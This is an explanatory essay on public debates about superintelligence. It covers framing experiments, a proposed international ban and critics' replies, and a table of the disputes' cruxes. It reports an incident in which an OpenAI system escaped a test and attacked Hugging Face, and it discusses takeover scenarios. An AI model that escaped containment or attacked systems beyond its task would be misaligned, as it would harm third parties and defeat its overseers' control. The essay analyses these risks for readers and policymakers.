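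When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control over AI. The result for the other outcome, whether AI would be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, the result for fear of losing control was also inconclusive.

Another 97 people read articles that openly warned of catastrophe. Afterward, they had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if opinions had shifted as if they hadn't. The result on losing control was inconclusive. People answered questions before and after reading, but the questions about safety testing differed between the two times, which may explain part of the drop in confidence.

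A text's claims therefore seem to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. But saying that a program thinks is much milder than calling it a god or a species. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would give all readers the same facts about a future machine, compare it to electricity for some and to a new species for others, and ask whether people could control it, trade with it or resist it.

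Warning about extinction may also be a poor way to get people's attention. Hoes and Gilardi found that people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), and report that concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work.

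### Should governments ban superintelligence?

In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence. He describes superintelligence as an agent rather than a tool, able to pursue its own objectives and overpower any country's security forces.

Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban on building superintelligence because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips, and because satellites can detect large data centres. Treaty members would use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build a superintelligence. He wants governments to act soon, because better algorithms and chips may make such projects too small to find.

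He is encouraged by efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. If a single superintelligence could destroy humanity, a treaty against it would have to work far better than that one has.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, replied the next month in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He argues that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, so ranking machines against people makes little sense. This resembles Kelly's objection that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. It only slightly weakens Miotti's case, because a machine that could defeat a country's defences would be just as dangerous if nobody called it intelligent.

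Kaplan also argues that self-improvement levels off. A programmer may cut the time a browser takes to load a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but never below zero. The example shows that a limit exists but not how far above human ability it is, and in chess the limit is well above the best players.

His most important claim is that computers have no goals except the ones people give them. He thinks a superintelligent AI would wait for instructions. As evidence, he describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and told the system to attempt complex attacks. Once free, it finished the task and reported its results.

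This supports Kaplan's view that the system hadn't acquired a new ultimate goal. But to cheat on the test, it attacked a real company, which OpenAI hadn't asked it to do. An AI can be dangerous without goals of its own if it pursues an assigned goal by means its makers would never have approved.

Kaplan's argument is stronger when he says that no clear test separates a superintelligence from other advanced AI, so a ban might have to stop all research in the field. Governments could limit computing power instead, but that would block some harmless projects and, if algorithms improve as Miotti expects, miss a growing number of dangerous ones.

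He adds that a large data centre might be streaming films or mining bitcoin. Inspectors could often rule that out, because those jobs use different equipment. But companies can use the same chips to train a new model or run an old one, so satellite images alone would not be enough to tell which they were doing.

### Who benefits from talk of a godlike machine?

In *The politics of superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), James O'Sullivan of University College Cork argues that talk of godlike AI serves the people who build it. Investors may pay more for a company they believe could soon build such an AI than for one that sells office software. Voters who think such a machine is inevitable may leave decisions about it to the few companies able to build it.

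O'Sullivan's argument is a good reason to check what AI companies say against the views of people with no stake in them, but it isn't evidence about what machines will be able to do. A claim can be true even if someone benefits from it. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A company that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason to say that AI is only a tool.

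Critics often argue that talk of extinction attracts investment and distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush to build AI made more people worry about extinction. More investment also wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect present harms.

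The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also count against the idea that talk of existential risk distracts individual readers from AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how much those harms would matter, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This just missed statistical significance after correction, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these results leave open whether talk of existential risk affects research funding or regulators' priorities.

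In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

The number has no defined scale, and it means something different in every field:

- *Speed.* A mind that worked 1,000 times as fast as a person would do a year's work in under nine hours.
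- *Chess.* A program that scored 1,000 points for every one its opponent scored would need a lead of 1,200 Elo points. In 2020, the best program was 676 points ahead of the best human.
- *Persuasion.* Elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, so a persuader 1,000 times as effective would have to move it by 8,300.
- *Draughts.* Nobody can do better than draw against perfect play.

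A machine therefore can't be 1,000 times better than people in every field. Like the comparison to a god, the number gives the impression of an enormous gap without any detail about what the machine could do.

Wang urged companies to put safety first and to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed with most of this but noticed that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the danger was the people who control the software.

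### What the disagreements turn on

We can test whether a dispute depends on a difference in kind by asking what would remain of it if both sides agreed on how far machines will surpass us. Kaplan and Miotti would still disagree about a superintelligent machine's goals, because Kaplan says that even such a machine would wait for instructions. Miotti would still have an argument if machines were no smarter than a human genius, because hundreds of millions of copies of them might overpower a state, as Karnofsky argues.

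| Question in dispute | What it mainly turns on |
|---|---|
| Will machines pursue goals that people didn't intend? | Alignment |
| Will people have time to adapt? | Speed |
| Will companies and governments limit what machines can do? | Institutions |
| Could people understand a machine's ideas or check its work? | A difference in kind (human concepts or practical time) |
| Could people recover after a hostile machine gained the upper hand? | A difference in kind (resistance) |

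The Forecasting Research Institute names four main reasons why its two groups disagreed. They differed on how soon AI will be far beyond people in all relevant domains, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how well society would respond, and whether an advanced AI would still find it difficult to kill everyone. The first three are about speed, alignment and institutions, and only the last comes close to being about whether superintelligence would differ in kind from human ability.

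Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people who expect superintelligence is also largely about institutions. They expect outside limits to hold back even an AI that improves itself, and they think people can control AI without aligning it. But institutions can also create the danger. A reader who agreed with most of Kaplan's reply pointed out that an AI with no will of its own could still contribute to a catastrophe if an army or police force used it and nobody there took responsibility for what it did.

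Whether people could recover from a mistake matters most for the choice between a ban and gradual regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, which means preparing society to adapt when something unexpected goes wrong. Miotti wants to prevent superintelligence altogether because he thinks people might not survive it. If a hostile machine would be impossible to resist, resilience would come too late, and a ban could be worth giving up many of AI's benefits. If people could still stop the machine, a ban might give up those benefits, such as the faster vaccine development Kaplan hopes for, when less drastic precautions would be enough. Even this choice depends partly on alignment, because people would not need to resist a machine whose goals matched theirs.
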